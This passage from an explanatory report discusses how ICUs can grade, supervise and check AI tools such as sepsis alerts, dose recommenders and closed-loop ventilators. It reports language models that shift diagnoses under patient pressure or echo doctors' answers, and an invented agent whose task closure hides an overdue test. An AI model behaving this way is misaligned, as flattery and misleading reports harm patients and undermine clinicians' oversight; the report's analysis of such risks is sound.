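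The two papers number their tiers differently. In Pan and colleagues' scheme, Tier 3 allows software to carry out low-risk steps within set rules, such as scheduling a follow-up, while Tier 0 is the strictest class and covers tasks that staff may not delegate at all. If two departments in a hospital adopt different schemes, "Tier 3" could mean "go ahead" in one and "stop" in the other.

### Reversing an action and rescuing a patient

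The noradrenaline example also shows a weakness in grading uses by reversibility. A nurse can turn the pump down at any time, but she will only do so if she knows something is wrong.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, separate two things that the word "reversible" tends to blur. Reversibility is whether staff can undo an action. Recoverability is whether they can still bring the patient's care back to an acceptable course. They divide the remaining room for correction into three parts:

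- biological reserve, meaning whether the patient's body can still respond to a correction;
- operational reserve, meaning whether staff can monitor, review and step in soon enough;
- epistemic reserve, meaning whether staff have enough reliable information to see that a correction is needed.

The woman may be easier to rescue from a litre of fluid than from a doubled noradrenaline rate, even though the fluid is less reversible. Staff can lower the noradrenaline rate again, but they have little practical chance to correct it in time if the nurse is at another bed and nobody will look at the woman's fingers for an hour. They cannot take back the fluid, but if they are watching her lungs, they can stop giving more, support her breathing and use drugs that make her kidneys remove water.

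A series of small steps can also leave little chance to correct an error. Liu and Liu describe an AI agent that manages a patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests. The agent postpones a test because the patient is travelling, continues the approved dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task may remove the only reminder that the test is overdue. In the ICU, a recommender that proposes 250 mL of fluid every hour will have proposed two litres by the end of an eight-hour shift, but someone who grades each suggestion separately will see eight small, low-risk decisions.

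The warfarin case is invented, and Liu and Liu say their proposed measures of reserve still need testing. The distinction still improves the second question in the decision aid. A unit can ask whether staff would notice the error and correct the patient's course in the time available, rather than only whether the decision is reversible.

### Five levels of freedom to act

The tiers were written for software that produces text, and none of the three questions asks whether the software can carry out its own advice. The autonomy levels fill that gap. In their paper on delegated action, Liu and Liu name them as follows:

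- A0, informational support;
- A1, advisory decision support;
- A2, human-confirmed execution;
- A3, bounded delegated action;
- A4, adaptive autonomous management.

A use moves from A1 to A2 when the software prepares an action that is ready to run. At A1, the dose recommender displays a noradrenaline rate, and the doctor has to write the order herself. At A2, it fills in the order and she releases it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a review, draws a related distinction in degree of agency between drafting a set of orders for approval and placing them autonomously.

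At A2, the clinician's authorisation must be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who approves ten pre-filled orders without opening them has not met this standard. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports a similar one in a draft Utah law, which requires a clinician to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual".

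A use moves from A2 to A3 when the software can act without anyone authorising that particular action at the time. General permission given earlier doesn't count, so if an intensivist sets upper and lower limits for the noradrenaline pump in the morning and software adjusts the rate within them all day, the use is A3.

Liu and Liu grade each pairing of a task and an action within a workflow, because one product can operate at several levels. The recommender is A1 when it displays a dose, A2 when it prepares the order and A3 when it controls the pump, all with the same underlying model. A ventilator would have three grades if it showed a trend, suggested a trial of breathing without support and changed the oxygen by itself. IMDRF (2025) similarly treats two otherwise identical software products as distinct devices if their intended contexts of use differ.

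A hospital can raise a tool's autonomy level by switching on one-click ordering, even if the maker hasn't changed the model. Whoever controls the settings should have to regrade the use before making such a change.

Some uses are hard to place. A sepsis alert, for example, pages a nurse without anyone approving the page. The alert is A3 if paging counts as a clinical action, but A1 if only treatment does. The table below grades it A1 because a page changes nothing for the patient until the nurse responds, though another grader could reasonably disagree. Liu and Liu say that independent researchers still have to test whether people agree on the levels, and their own examples only illustrate the reasoning. They also stress that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a use, so a hospital shouldn't treat A4 as the goal.

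### What data scientists and ICU staff preferred

In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) identified six core tasks from observations of 30 morning shifts in six ICUs. They then surveyed 19 data scientists using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The survey ended after three rounds, when agreement on every task had passed 70%.

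The experts chose among four levels of teamwork. At level 1, AI adds nothing useful. At level 2, it helps a human who is always needed. At level 3, AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable. At level 4, AI does the task without human input, and people step in only as troubleshooters. The final choices were:

- level 4 for monitoring patient data (72.7%);
- level 3 for documentation (90.1%) and for analysing medical data (100%);
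- level 2 for prescribing and for diagnosis (90.1% each);
- level 1 for interacting with patients (90.1%).

The group split 53% to 47% over whether, on ethical and social grounds, anyone should use AI for diagnosis. All of them opposed using it to interact with patients.

Monitoring was the only one of the six tasks for which the experts preferred full automation, and it had the weakest agreement, at 72.7%. That figure may also rest on fewer people than the full panel. Bienefeld and colleagues report a single dissenting expert as 9.1%, which implies eleven respondents rather than nineteen. On that basis, 72.7% would be eight people, and one changed vote would have left monitoring short of consensus. One expert defended automation by saying that if the system failed at times, "it's not that patients will die from this", but that is hard to accept in the case of a patient with septic shock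 who needs antibiotics within the hour.

The 36 nurses and 25 physicians in the study gave interviews instead of voting. They largely shared the data scientists' preferences, with a condition about monitoring. A nurse explained that existing systems still had to be watched, which made the work "more like a double effort" and left less time for patients. Automation helps her only if the system is good enough for her to stop watching it. A junior doctor welcomed help with drug interactions but thought it too dangerous for a system to start a treatment directly.

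Bienefeld and colleagues turned the results into a flowchart that, unlike the risk tiers, depends mainly on how reliable the AI is, whether clinicians can interpret it and who is accountable. If reliability is near perfect and there are no ethical or social objections, the flowchart leads to level 4. If the AI is neither reliable nor interpretable and clinicians remain accountable, the hospital should stay at level 1 or not use the AI.

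### The device regulators' matrix

Manufacturers may also give a hospital a grade from the 2014 IMDRF scheme, which sorts medical software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest). The FDA explains that the category depends on the patient's situation and on whether the output is used to treat or diagnose, to drive clinical management, or only to inform it. In a critical situation, these three uses fall into categories IV, III and II respectively.

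The IMDRF matrix separates ICU tools only by the purpose of their output, because almost every ICU patient is in a critical situation. A sepsis alert would usually be category III, because IMDRF counts identifying early signs of disease as driving management. The matrix helps a purchaser understand what a maker has told regulators, but it doesn't determine who should check a dose overnight.

### Grading the four tools

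A unit should grade each use as if nobody will catch the tool's errors, so that a planned review cannot lower the grade.

The two grades serve different practical purposes. The risk tier indicates how thoroughly to check an output and how senior the checker should be. In Tier 1, the user reads the output. In Tier 2, someone compares it with the record or another reliable source, and a senior clinician reviews any output that informs treatment. In Tier 3, the hospital must first formally approve the use and name the people accountable for it.

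The autonomy level indicates when the check has to happen. At A0 and A1, it happens while the clinician is deciding what to do, and at A2, before she releases the prepared action. At A3, nobody checks each action beforehand, so staff must set limits in advance, watch the patient continuously and be able to take over. None of the four tools needs A4, and neither scheme includes evidence to support using it in an ICU.

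The table applies these rules. Its grades and minimum supervision levels are inferences from the published schemes, and no study has tested them in this combination.

| Use | Risk tier | Autonomy level | Minimum supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert that prompts a nurse to examine the patient | 2 | A1 | The nurse examines the patient before anyone starts treatment, and a senior clinician reviews any treatment that follows. Scheduled observations continue when there is no alert. |
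| Sepsis alert that also prepares antibiotic orders | 3 | A2 | The hospital approves the use formally. A doctor examines the patient, checks allergies and releases each order separately. |
| Dose recommender that displays a dose | 3 | A1 | The hospital approves the use formally. The doctor examines the patient and writes the order. A senior clinician agrees a range in advance, and the doctor calls again before going outside it. |
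| Dose recommender that fills in the order | 3 | A2 | As for a displayed dose. The doctor also confirms the patient, the drug, the rate and the measurements behind it before releasing the order. |
| Language-model summary for the ward round | 2 | A0 | A doctor checks it against the record, including what it may have left out, such as allergies. The intensivist reviews anything that informs treatment. |
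| Closed-loop ventilator | 3 | A3 | The hospital approves the use formally. A doctor sets limits for this patient. A nurse watches her and can return the machine to fixed settings. Staff check its readings by another method. |

The agreed range for the recommender is a compromise. If the recommender issues a dose every hour for each of five patients, senior review of every dose would mean 40 calls in an eight-hour shift, and the calls would soon become a formality. With a range, the senior clinician can focus on the larger changes. The range also has to limit the total over a shift, or eight small volumes of fluid could all be given without senior review.

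The schemes differ most on the sepsis alert. The data scientists would fully automate monitoring, while the tiers require a clinician to validate any output that informs treatment. The unit can resolve much of this conflict by splitting the task. Software can monitor heart rate and temperature without anyone approving each reading, while a nurse still decides what an alert means for her patient. This doesn't help when the software misses a case, because the nurse gets no alert to review, so scheduled observations have to continue even though they take up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

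The displayed dose has a low autonomy level, A1, but a worrying tier. The Delphi experts also accepted AI help with prescribing as long as a human was in charge, but Devanand and colleagues would keep a language model out of dosing altogether in routine care. The unit should follow the stricter grade, since the patient receives the same wrong dose whether it was entered by the software or by a doctor who accepted its suggestion.

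The ward-round summary shows the danger of grading by autonomy alone, because at A0 it would get the least attention of the four tools. Pan and colleagues also rate summarising a patient's past results and drugs as a low-risk assistive task, although they require a check for omissions. Devanand and colleagues put the ward-round summary in Tier 2, which seems right, because a whole team may plan from it. Liu and Liu, in their work on recoverability, point out that a single summary stored in the record may also influence later clinicians and later software.

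The ventilator does not fit the tiers well. Choosing ventilator settings is a Tier 3 task, which would limit a language model to research or a pilot. But Devanand and colleagues based that restriction partly on the limits of general-purpose language models, and a purpose-built ventilator is a different kind of machine, with its own testing and regulator. The restriction should not automatically apply to it, although the potential for harm remains.

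Liu and Liu (2026) propose a better test for machines in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, which concerns AI that acts physically on patients. They would limit a machine's authority according to whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or compensate for its effects, and whether those effects stay within bounds. If a use fails these criteria, the hospital should restrict, redesign or refuse it.

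The woman's ventilator might not meet the detection criterion, because its display will look normal if the finger probe reads too high. A blood sample from an artery would reveal the error by measuring her oxygen directly, but only when somebody takes one. Until then, the unit could set a minimum for the oxygen the machine delivers. This framework is also conceptual and untested. Jialin Liu and Siru Liu co-wrote all four papers cited here under their names, so the agreement among those papers is not independent support.

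### Should a better model get a lower grade?

The risk tiers don't account for how often a model is wrong. In an invented example, two models each recommend 120 doses a day. One is wrong once in 20 doses, or six times a day, and the other once in 1,000, or about once every eight days. Both are in Tier 3. IMDRF notes that standard approaches often describe risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. By that definition, the tiers cover severity but leave out probability.

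Devanand and colleagues set tier boundaries by clinical consequences rather than the model's technical features because, in their view, oversight should increase with risk "irrespective of the sophistication of the underlying system". The same output may be acceptable in one setting but not in another, and clinicians can easily mistake a fluent answer for a reliable one.

There are good reasons to grade a use by harm, reversibility and freedom to act rather than by error rate. When a hospital first grades a tool, it seldom knows the error rate among its own patients, and the manufacturer's figure may come from patients who were less ill. A wrong dose also does as much damage when such errors are rare, and staff who have seen hundreds of correct doses are less likely to catch it.

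But the reply is less convincing when a model's performance has been measured. A new model's reputation is a poor reason to lower a tier, but a low error rate, measured in the same unit on the same task, is a much better one. The paper's case for Tier 3 also depends partly on model quality, since it describes the tier's tasks as beyond the "current validated capabilities" of general-purpose language models. If researchers validated a model for dosing, that reason would no longer apply, but a wrong dose would still do as much harm.

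The two positions fit together if consequences determine how much evidence a use needs, and the evidence then determines what the hospital permits. Bruce reports in *AMA* (2026) that the American Medical Association takes a similar view of AI agents, saying they must earn clinical authority through evidence. In their paper on physical action, Liu and Liu add that a machine must show competence, but however competent it is, its authority should not exceed what staff could recover from if it failed.

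A tool's performance could also determine which cases it handles alone. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting AI act autonomously for patients who meet defined criteria and only support clinicians with the rest. That could save review time where the tool is strongest. In an ICU, however, a patient who meets the criteria can stop meeting them within an hour, so the unit would need to reliably detect the change and tell the nurse that the decision is hers again.

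Good results from the unit's own patients could justify giving the dose recommender a wider agreed range and calling the intensivist less often. The bedside examination would still be needed, because the doctor may hear crackles in the woman's lungs, which the recommender has no data about.

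## Deciding whether an output counts as reference, colleague's input or instruction

Staff can use an output's risk tier to decide how thoroughly to check it, but they also need to know what kind of check to make. Devanand and colleagues compare outputs that inform a clinician's reasoning to a reference source and to a junior colleague. Elsewhere they specify a "capable but unsupervised junior colleague", whose work is a useful starting point but needs verification and independent judgement before anyone acts on it.

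These comparisons call for different checks. A doctor using a textbook mostly trusts it and checks whether it applies to her patient, but she checks whether a junior doctor's report on a patient is true. If the unit says only that an output is advisory, staff won't all choose the same check. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, clinicians who diagnose melanoma disagreed over whether an AI opinion was like an expert's, a peer's or that of a "less expert colleague".

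### Four answers a unit can give

A unit can prevent this by defining the status of the AI's output for each use. The table lists the two comparisons from Devanand and colleagues, plus a second opinion and an instruction.

| Standing | What staff do before acting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference material | Open the source and check that it applies to this patient | A language model's explanation of a guideline on vasopressors |
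| A junior colleague's input | Check the facts against the record or the patient, then check the reasoning | The ward-round summary, or a displayed dose |
| A second opinion | Form a view first, then compare the two and investigate any difference | A list of possible diagnoses that the doctor requests after writing her own |
| An instruction or protocol | Follow it unless there is a reason not to | A sepsis alert that sends the nurse to examine the patient |

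One page of output can contain different kinds of statement. Suppose a summary for the woman with septic shock gives her lactate as 4.1 mmol/L, adds that guidelines recommend noradrenaline first, and suggests another litre of fluid. The lactate is a fact about her, which a doctor can check in the laboratory system. The noradrenaline recommendation is reference material. The suggestion of more fluid is a treatment proposal, which doesn't belong in a summary that the unit approved only for preparing the round.

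The closed-loop ventilator has no row because it acts before anyone can weigh its output.

### How far an output resembles a junior's advice

Senior doctors trust junior doctors for reasons that mostly don't apply to software. Comparing AI output to a junior doctor's proposals is still attractive because ICU staff already know how to handle those proposals. *Artificial intelligence in acute medicine* (Cecconi, Greco, Shickel and colleagues, 2024) goes further and describes AI as evolving from a tool to an assistant and potentially a colleague.

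A junior doctor who proposes a litre of fluid for the woman has probably listened to her lungs first, and the intensivist can send the doctor back to listen again. The dose recommender can't examine her and works only from what someone has recorded.

A senior learns less from questioning a language model than from questioning a junior, because the model may change its answer under pressure alone. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models in conversations where a patient pressed a mistaken belief for three turns. On average, the models switched their leading diagnosis to the patient's belief in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that belief was close to the correct diagnosis. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the close cases but adopted the patient's belief in only 15.7%, so it often moved to a third diagnosis. The pressure came from patients,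 so a consultant who asks "are you sure?" might have more or less effect. It is safer to ask which measurement supports the proposal and then look that measurement up.

A good junior colleague admits when a problem is beyond her ability. Language models can also express doubt, but Réa-Neto and Vieira (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care*, warn that the models' stated confidence is not reliably calibrated. Answers given with 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time.

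A hospital can establish a track record for software faster than for a junior doctor. After six months, seniors know that a particular resident is careful with drug charts and slow to call for help. A hospital could run a dose recommender on a thousand old cases in far less time and count its errors. However, that record applies only to the version tested and may no longer hold after an update. Even a fixed version's output can vary. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found in *From Tool to Teammate* that a customised GPT-4 could give different doctors different diagnostic assessments of the same written case.

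Finally, a junior carries responsibility and can lose her licence, whereas Devanand and colleagues point out that a language model bears no moral or legal accountability. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra have proposed licensing AI systems much as regulators license doctors. Under their proposal, as summarised in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, boards could put a system on probation or revoke its licence, and would keep a public database of disciplined models. The supervising clinician and the institution would still be liable for higher-risk functions, which would presumably include most ICU uses.

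Comparing the software to a colleague helps staff decide how to check its output, but it is a poor guide to how much they should trust it. Staff should check the output as they would a new resident's work on her first night, and they shouldn't check it less merely because the software has been in the unit for a year.

### Why a generated answer is not a textbook

Editors review a textbook before printing, and every reader of an edition sees the same page, so somebody will probably notice a wrong dose and the publisher can issue a correction. A language model generates a new answer each time, so a wrong dose may appear only once, to one doctor. Devanand and colleagues add that these models can't independently verify their facts or sources and may rely on outdated training data. They give the example of a trainee who learns an inaccurate resuscitation sequence from a model and then uses it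 in an emergency.

The guideline should therefore count as the reference, and the model as a way to find the right passage. The doctor confirms that the guideline contains the recommendation, then decides whether it applies to her patient. A model might correctly report the initial volume of fluid the guideline recommends, but a doctor who hears crackles in the woman's lungs still has to decide whether to give all of it.

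A textbook also makes no claims about an individual patient, so an answer about a named patient is never reference material. Once the doctor pastes in the woman's results and asks what to do, the answer is about the woman, and the doctor has to check it as she would a junior's input.

### Why agreement from a language model adds little

Doctors value a second opinion because the second doctor might notice what the first missed. A patient quoted in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* considered AI output "just data", like the readings from a heart monitor, and refused to call it a second opinion.

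Réa-Neto and Vieira argue for caution because a clinician and a language model typically reason from the same record, with the same gaps and assumptions, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor must decide whether patients in shock need more fluid. She and the model are each right for 800 of 1,000 patients.

If their errors are independent, both are wrong by chance for 200 × 200 ÷ 1,000 = 40 patients, and both are right for 640. They agree on 680 patients, and the shared answer is right for 94% of them.

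Now suppose that half of each one's errors come from the record, perhaps because nobody wrote down the fluid patients received in the ambulance. Both are therefore wrong about the same 100 patients. Among the other 900, each makes 100 errors independently, and about 11 of those coincide.

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
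| Independent | 640 | 40 | 320 | 94% |
| Half shared | 711 | 111 | 178 | 86% |
| All shared | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% |

The model's agreement multiplies the odds that the doctor is right by the ratio of how often it agrees when she is right to how often it agrees when she is wrong. Her odds start at 4 to 1. With independent errors, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4, so the odds rise to 16 to 1. With half the errors shared, it is about 0.89 ÷ 0.56 = 1.6, and the odds rise only to 6.4 to 1. If all the errors are shared, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

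Disagreement is more useful than agreement, so staff should give it more attention. In both of the first two rows, the doctor is right in only half of the disagreements, so a conflicting answer should lower her confidence from 80% to 50% and prompt her to reassess the patient.

Some evidence suggests that doctors and software share many errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In 120 of these, the software ran in the background and the doctor never saw its suggestions. Its main suggestion was wrong in 47, and in 19 of those the doctor's first diagnosis was the same wrong one. The two agreed on a correct diagnosis in another 47. When they agreed, they were therefore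 correct in 47 of 66 consultations, or 71%, compared with 51% for the doctors' first diagnoses overall.

A diagnosis was more likely to be correct when the doctor and the software agreed. But there are so many possible diagnoses that independent errors would rarely coincide, so if their errors had been independent, nearly 100% of the shared diagnoses should have been correct. The software's only input was a conversation that the doctor steered, much as an ICU model's input includes notes that the doctor wrote. These were difficult primary-care cases, so the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller in an ICU. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

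Agreement means even less if the doctor shows the model her answer first. Everett and colleagues randomised 70 American doctors to consult the customised GPT-4 either before or after reaching their own view. Those who consulted it afterwards were told to paste in their answers with the case, and the system prompt instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a later check of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time in that group, compared with 3% when the model had not received a doctor's answers. A doctor who wants a second opinion should write down her own view and keep it out of the prompt.

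Réa-Neto and Vieira recommend that clinicians make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output in high-risk decisions. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) warns that trainees who always see the AI's diagnoses first may never learn to produce their own. Everett and colleagues, however, found no overall benefit from having doctors answer first. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's answer first and 82% when they saw it second, a difference that was not significant, and seeing it first gave better scores for the final diagnosis and next steps. The model tended to repeat the doctors' answers, which may have made it less useful to the second group. For now, the argument for thinking first rests on independence and training, since this trial did not show better decisions.

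Asking another model doesn't solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the benchmark questions that both got wrong.

Better confirmation comes from new information. Réa-Neto and Vieira describe an illustrative patient, a 74-year-old woman whose oxygen level falls on her tenth day on a ventilator. Her doctors suspect a blood clot in the lungs, and bedside ultrasound supports this by showing that the right side of her heart has enlarged. A language model suggests rarer causes, which they consider and reject. They treat the clot and record that the model's agreement was not independent confirmation. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski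 and colleagues, 2023) quotes an ICU clinician with a similar approach. If the software disagreed about fluid, this clinician would walk into the room, raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, use ultrasound, and then choose the volume.

### How clinicians treat the same advice

That clinician was one of 24 whom Sivaraman and colleagues recruited from the ICUs of an academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Most were attending physicians. Each thought aloud over a video call while deciding on fluid and vasopressors for four real patients from a research database, the first without AI and the other three with it. The recommendations came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known research model, trained on data from 18,143 past patients with sepsis. The researchers chose moments when its recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done.

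The clinicians made the same choice as the model in about 42% of decisions when they saw its recommendation, compared with 33% when they didn't. That small average difference concealed four patterns:

- **Ignore (7 clinicians).** Their own assessment settled every decision, although a conflicting recommendation made some of them less confident.
- **Negotiate (12).** They took some parts of the advice and rejected or delayed others. One didn't object to a small dose of noradrenaline but would have given fluid first and waited a couple of hours.
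- **Consider (3).** They followed the whole recommendation when unsure and rejected it when confident.
- **Rely (2).** They accepted at least part of the advice every time.

In effect, clinicians gave the same software different levels of authority. The level didn't appear to depend on seniority, and both clinicians who relied on the model were attendings, so a unit can't assume that senior staff will be sceptical.

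Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest to appropriate reliance. That seems reasonable for a junior colleague's input, but the study can't show that negotiation leads to better treatment, because nobody knew the right answer for these patients. Another drawback is that a doctor who accepts the vasopressor but refuses the fluid is giving a combination the model didn't recommend, so evidence about the model's recommendations doesn't apply to it. The unit should record that combination as the doctor's own plan.

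Nurses have described a stricter approach. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven focus groups in which 38 ICU nurses from two Istanbul hospitals discussed five scenarios, including a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation. The nurses wanted to be able to verify, question, delay or override the software's recommendations. One said she would first check whether the monitor's numbers were right and then reassess the patient. Another said nurses already question doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow AI directly. A third said "the fault is ours" if a patient came to harm because nurses had followed AI without question.

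These are good intentions, but 35 of the 38 had rarely or never used AI for problems in the ICU. They were in a calm discussion with colleagues, predicting how they would behave. A nurse with two unstable patients and a tool that seems reliable may check less than she expects to.

### How advice turns into an instruction

A unit can call an output advisory and still make it hard to refuse. None of the studies described so far measured how defaults, targets or requirements to give a reason affect refusals, so the examples here are invented and the argument is based on how orders and incentives work.

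The dose recommender gives a doctor with five patients 40 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. If accepting one takes two seconds and refusing one takes a minute because she must type a reason, accepting them all takes 80 seconds and refusing them all takes 40 minutes. Requiring reasons does help a unit learn why staff reject advice, but a fairer design would ask for a short reason for a sample of both acceptances and refusals.

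Default orders work similarly. If a noradrenaline order is already ticked in a set with eleven routine items, the doctor is likely to sign it along with the rest. If the unit leaves that box empty, the doctor has to choose the drug deliberately.

Performance targets can remove the choice. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for 100 patients, of whom 30 have sepsis, and managers want 90% of alerts to lead to antibiotics within an hour. Staff can meet that target only by treating at least 60 patients who don't have sepsis. A better target would measure how quickly someone examines each patient and how quickly those with sepsis get antibiotics after that.

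Advice also gains authority as it moves down the hierarchy. A recommended dose is advice when the doctor reads it, but once she orders it, the nurse sees a doctor's order and may not know that software proposed the dose. Labelling the order as software-suggested would give the nurse a reason to double-check it. Residents will also learn to follow the tool if the intensivist asks why they departed from it but never why they followed it.

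Colleagues can have this effect without giving orders. Sivaraman and colleagues showed participants how often other clinicians had chosen each treatment. One participant dropped a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing that few others would have done so. Three worried that the display would steer novices towards common mistakes.

### When an instruction is the better choice

A unit should sometimes explicitly designate an output as an instruction. This makes sense when delay is dangerous, the required action does little harm if the alert is false, and staff would otherwise respond differently for no good reason. Sending a nurse to examine a patient after a sepsis alert meets all three conditions. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of the nurse's time, while a missed case could deprive the patient of the first hour of treatment. Starting antibiotics automatically would be harder to justify,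 because it could immediately harm a patient with a severe penicillin allergy.

An instruction should get its authority from a protocol that named clinicians have approved, with the software only triggering it. This division fits how clinicians judge advice. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, eight of the 24 clinicians expected the model to match the sepsis guidelines, and several said their trust would depend on credible evidence that it improved outcomes. Devanand and colleagues rule out treating a language model's output itself as an instruction.

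Even a good protocol needs exceptions. One of the Istanbul nurses worried that AI might draw her attention away while a patient with borderline oxygen or blood pressure got much worse, and said she should never focus on something less important. The protocol should let a nurse in that position hand the alert to a colleague immediately and record the reason afterwards.

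## Estimating how much wrong advice clinicians will catch

Nearly all the supervision described so far relies on a clinician noticing that an output is wrong. To judge how far it can rely on that, a hospital needs to estimate how often clinicians stop wrong advice and how often they refuse sound advice. The second estimate matters because a doctor who refused every recommendation would catch every error but get no benefit from the tool.

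Researchers have estimated both rates for intensive care doctors, but only in a simulation. Experiments on other tasks have produced very different results, and in some, clinicians missed most of the wrong advice.

### The Imperial College simulation

Researchers at Imperial College London ran the experiment most relevant to the dose recommender. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 ICU physicians in a simulated unit with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing a nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials.

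In each trial, the physician assessed the patient and chose hourly rates for fluid and noradrenaline. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses alongside four kinds of explanation, and the physician chose again. Physicians also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them. Before and after seeing the advice, they could ask a senior colleague for help, or ask for a second opinion if they were senior themselves.

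The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, always starting with a safe one to establish some trust. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers told the physicians that the tool had performed well on past records but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively.

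Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). In a few more unsafe trials, they asked for another opinion without stopping the dose. Counting those trials raises the figure to 92%, which the abstract gives as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice. But no senior doctor reviewed these cases, and Festor and colleagues assumed that a second doctor would most likely have refused the dose.

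That assumption is plausible for extreme doses, but a second person doesn't always help. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulation study in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. A hospital should therefore use 83% for a doctor working alone, and 92% only if a senior will answer the call and assess the patient afresh.

Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. (These figures can't average to the overall 83%, so one of the three is probably slightly off.) Juniors and seniors differed more in how often they asked for another opinion, which juniors did 70% of the time and seniors 28%. Including these requests, Festor and colleagues found that juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations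 and seniors 91%. Unsafe advice also prompted more requests, which rose from 40% before physicians saw any recommendation to 57% afterwards.

Physicians could be influenced by a recommendation even when they rejected it. They changed at least one of their own doses in 46% of trials. Safe advice shifted the noradrenaline rate by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while unsafe advice shifted it by 0.08, or 5.6 micrograms a minute for a 70 kg patient. Much of the influence seems to have been on physicians who also asked for help, which is reassuring if help is available. Still, a hospital that only counts accepted and rejected recommendations would miss this effect.

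### Where the physicians looked

Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen about 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they did not look back significantly more at the monitor or the chart. They had already assessed the patient, so they may have had little reason to look again. Even so, they may have caught many unsafe doses because the numbers looked wrong rather than because they rechecked the patient. If so, they would be less likely to catch an ordinary-looking dose that was wrong for the patient.

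The physicians also didn't clearly use the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report an average of 94 fixations (pauses of the eye) on explanations of unsafe advice and 75 on explanations of safe advice, but the sample was too small to establish whether that difference was real. The physicians' ratings of how useful they found an explanation were also unrelated to how much they had looked at it, so a hospital shouldn't choose a tool because staff say they like its explanations.

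In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the advice. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe dose to accepting it, and the other 36 did not change their decision. The experiment didn't test the more useful kind of challenge, in which a nurse warns a physician who is about to accept an unsafe dose. Physicians who resisted the nurse's scripted attempts might also resist such a warning.

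### Why 83% is probably a favourable estimate

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how often physicians would stop unsafe advice, because they defined "unsafe" conservatively. A recommender could also propose 500 mL of fluid when the woman with septic shock needs none, and that dose would look unremarkable.

The procedure also gave physicians good conditions for catching errors. They had examined the patient and committed to a dose before seeing the AI's. They were under no time pressure, and the researchers had allowed about seven minutes per patient. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than any hospital would tolerate, so physicians had fresh reasons to be suspicious.

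Each physician made only one treatment decision per patient. A system that makes recommendations every hour gives staff another chance to notice an error that persists. If the two chances were independent, staff would miss only about 3% of persistent errors both times (0.17 × 0.17). But a doctor who accepted a high noradrenaline rate at two o'clock will probably compare the three o'clock recommendation with it and see nothing odd.

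Some features of the experiment could have made errors harder to catch. A mannequin provides less information than a patient, and physicians couldn't watch how it responded to treatment. ICU physicians usually set a blood-pressure target and let the nurse adjust the rate, so the task was also unfamiliar. With only 76 unsafe trials, the 95% confidence interval for the 83% figure runs from 75% to 91%, and that range doesn't account for these differences.

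### Two larger experiments with written cases

Before the simulation, many of the same researchers studied dose advice with vignettes, which are short case descriptions on a computer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 ICU doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with a list of the factors that most influenced it.

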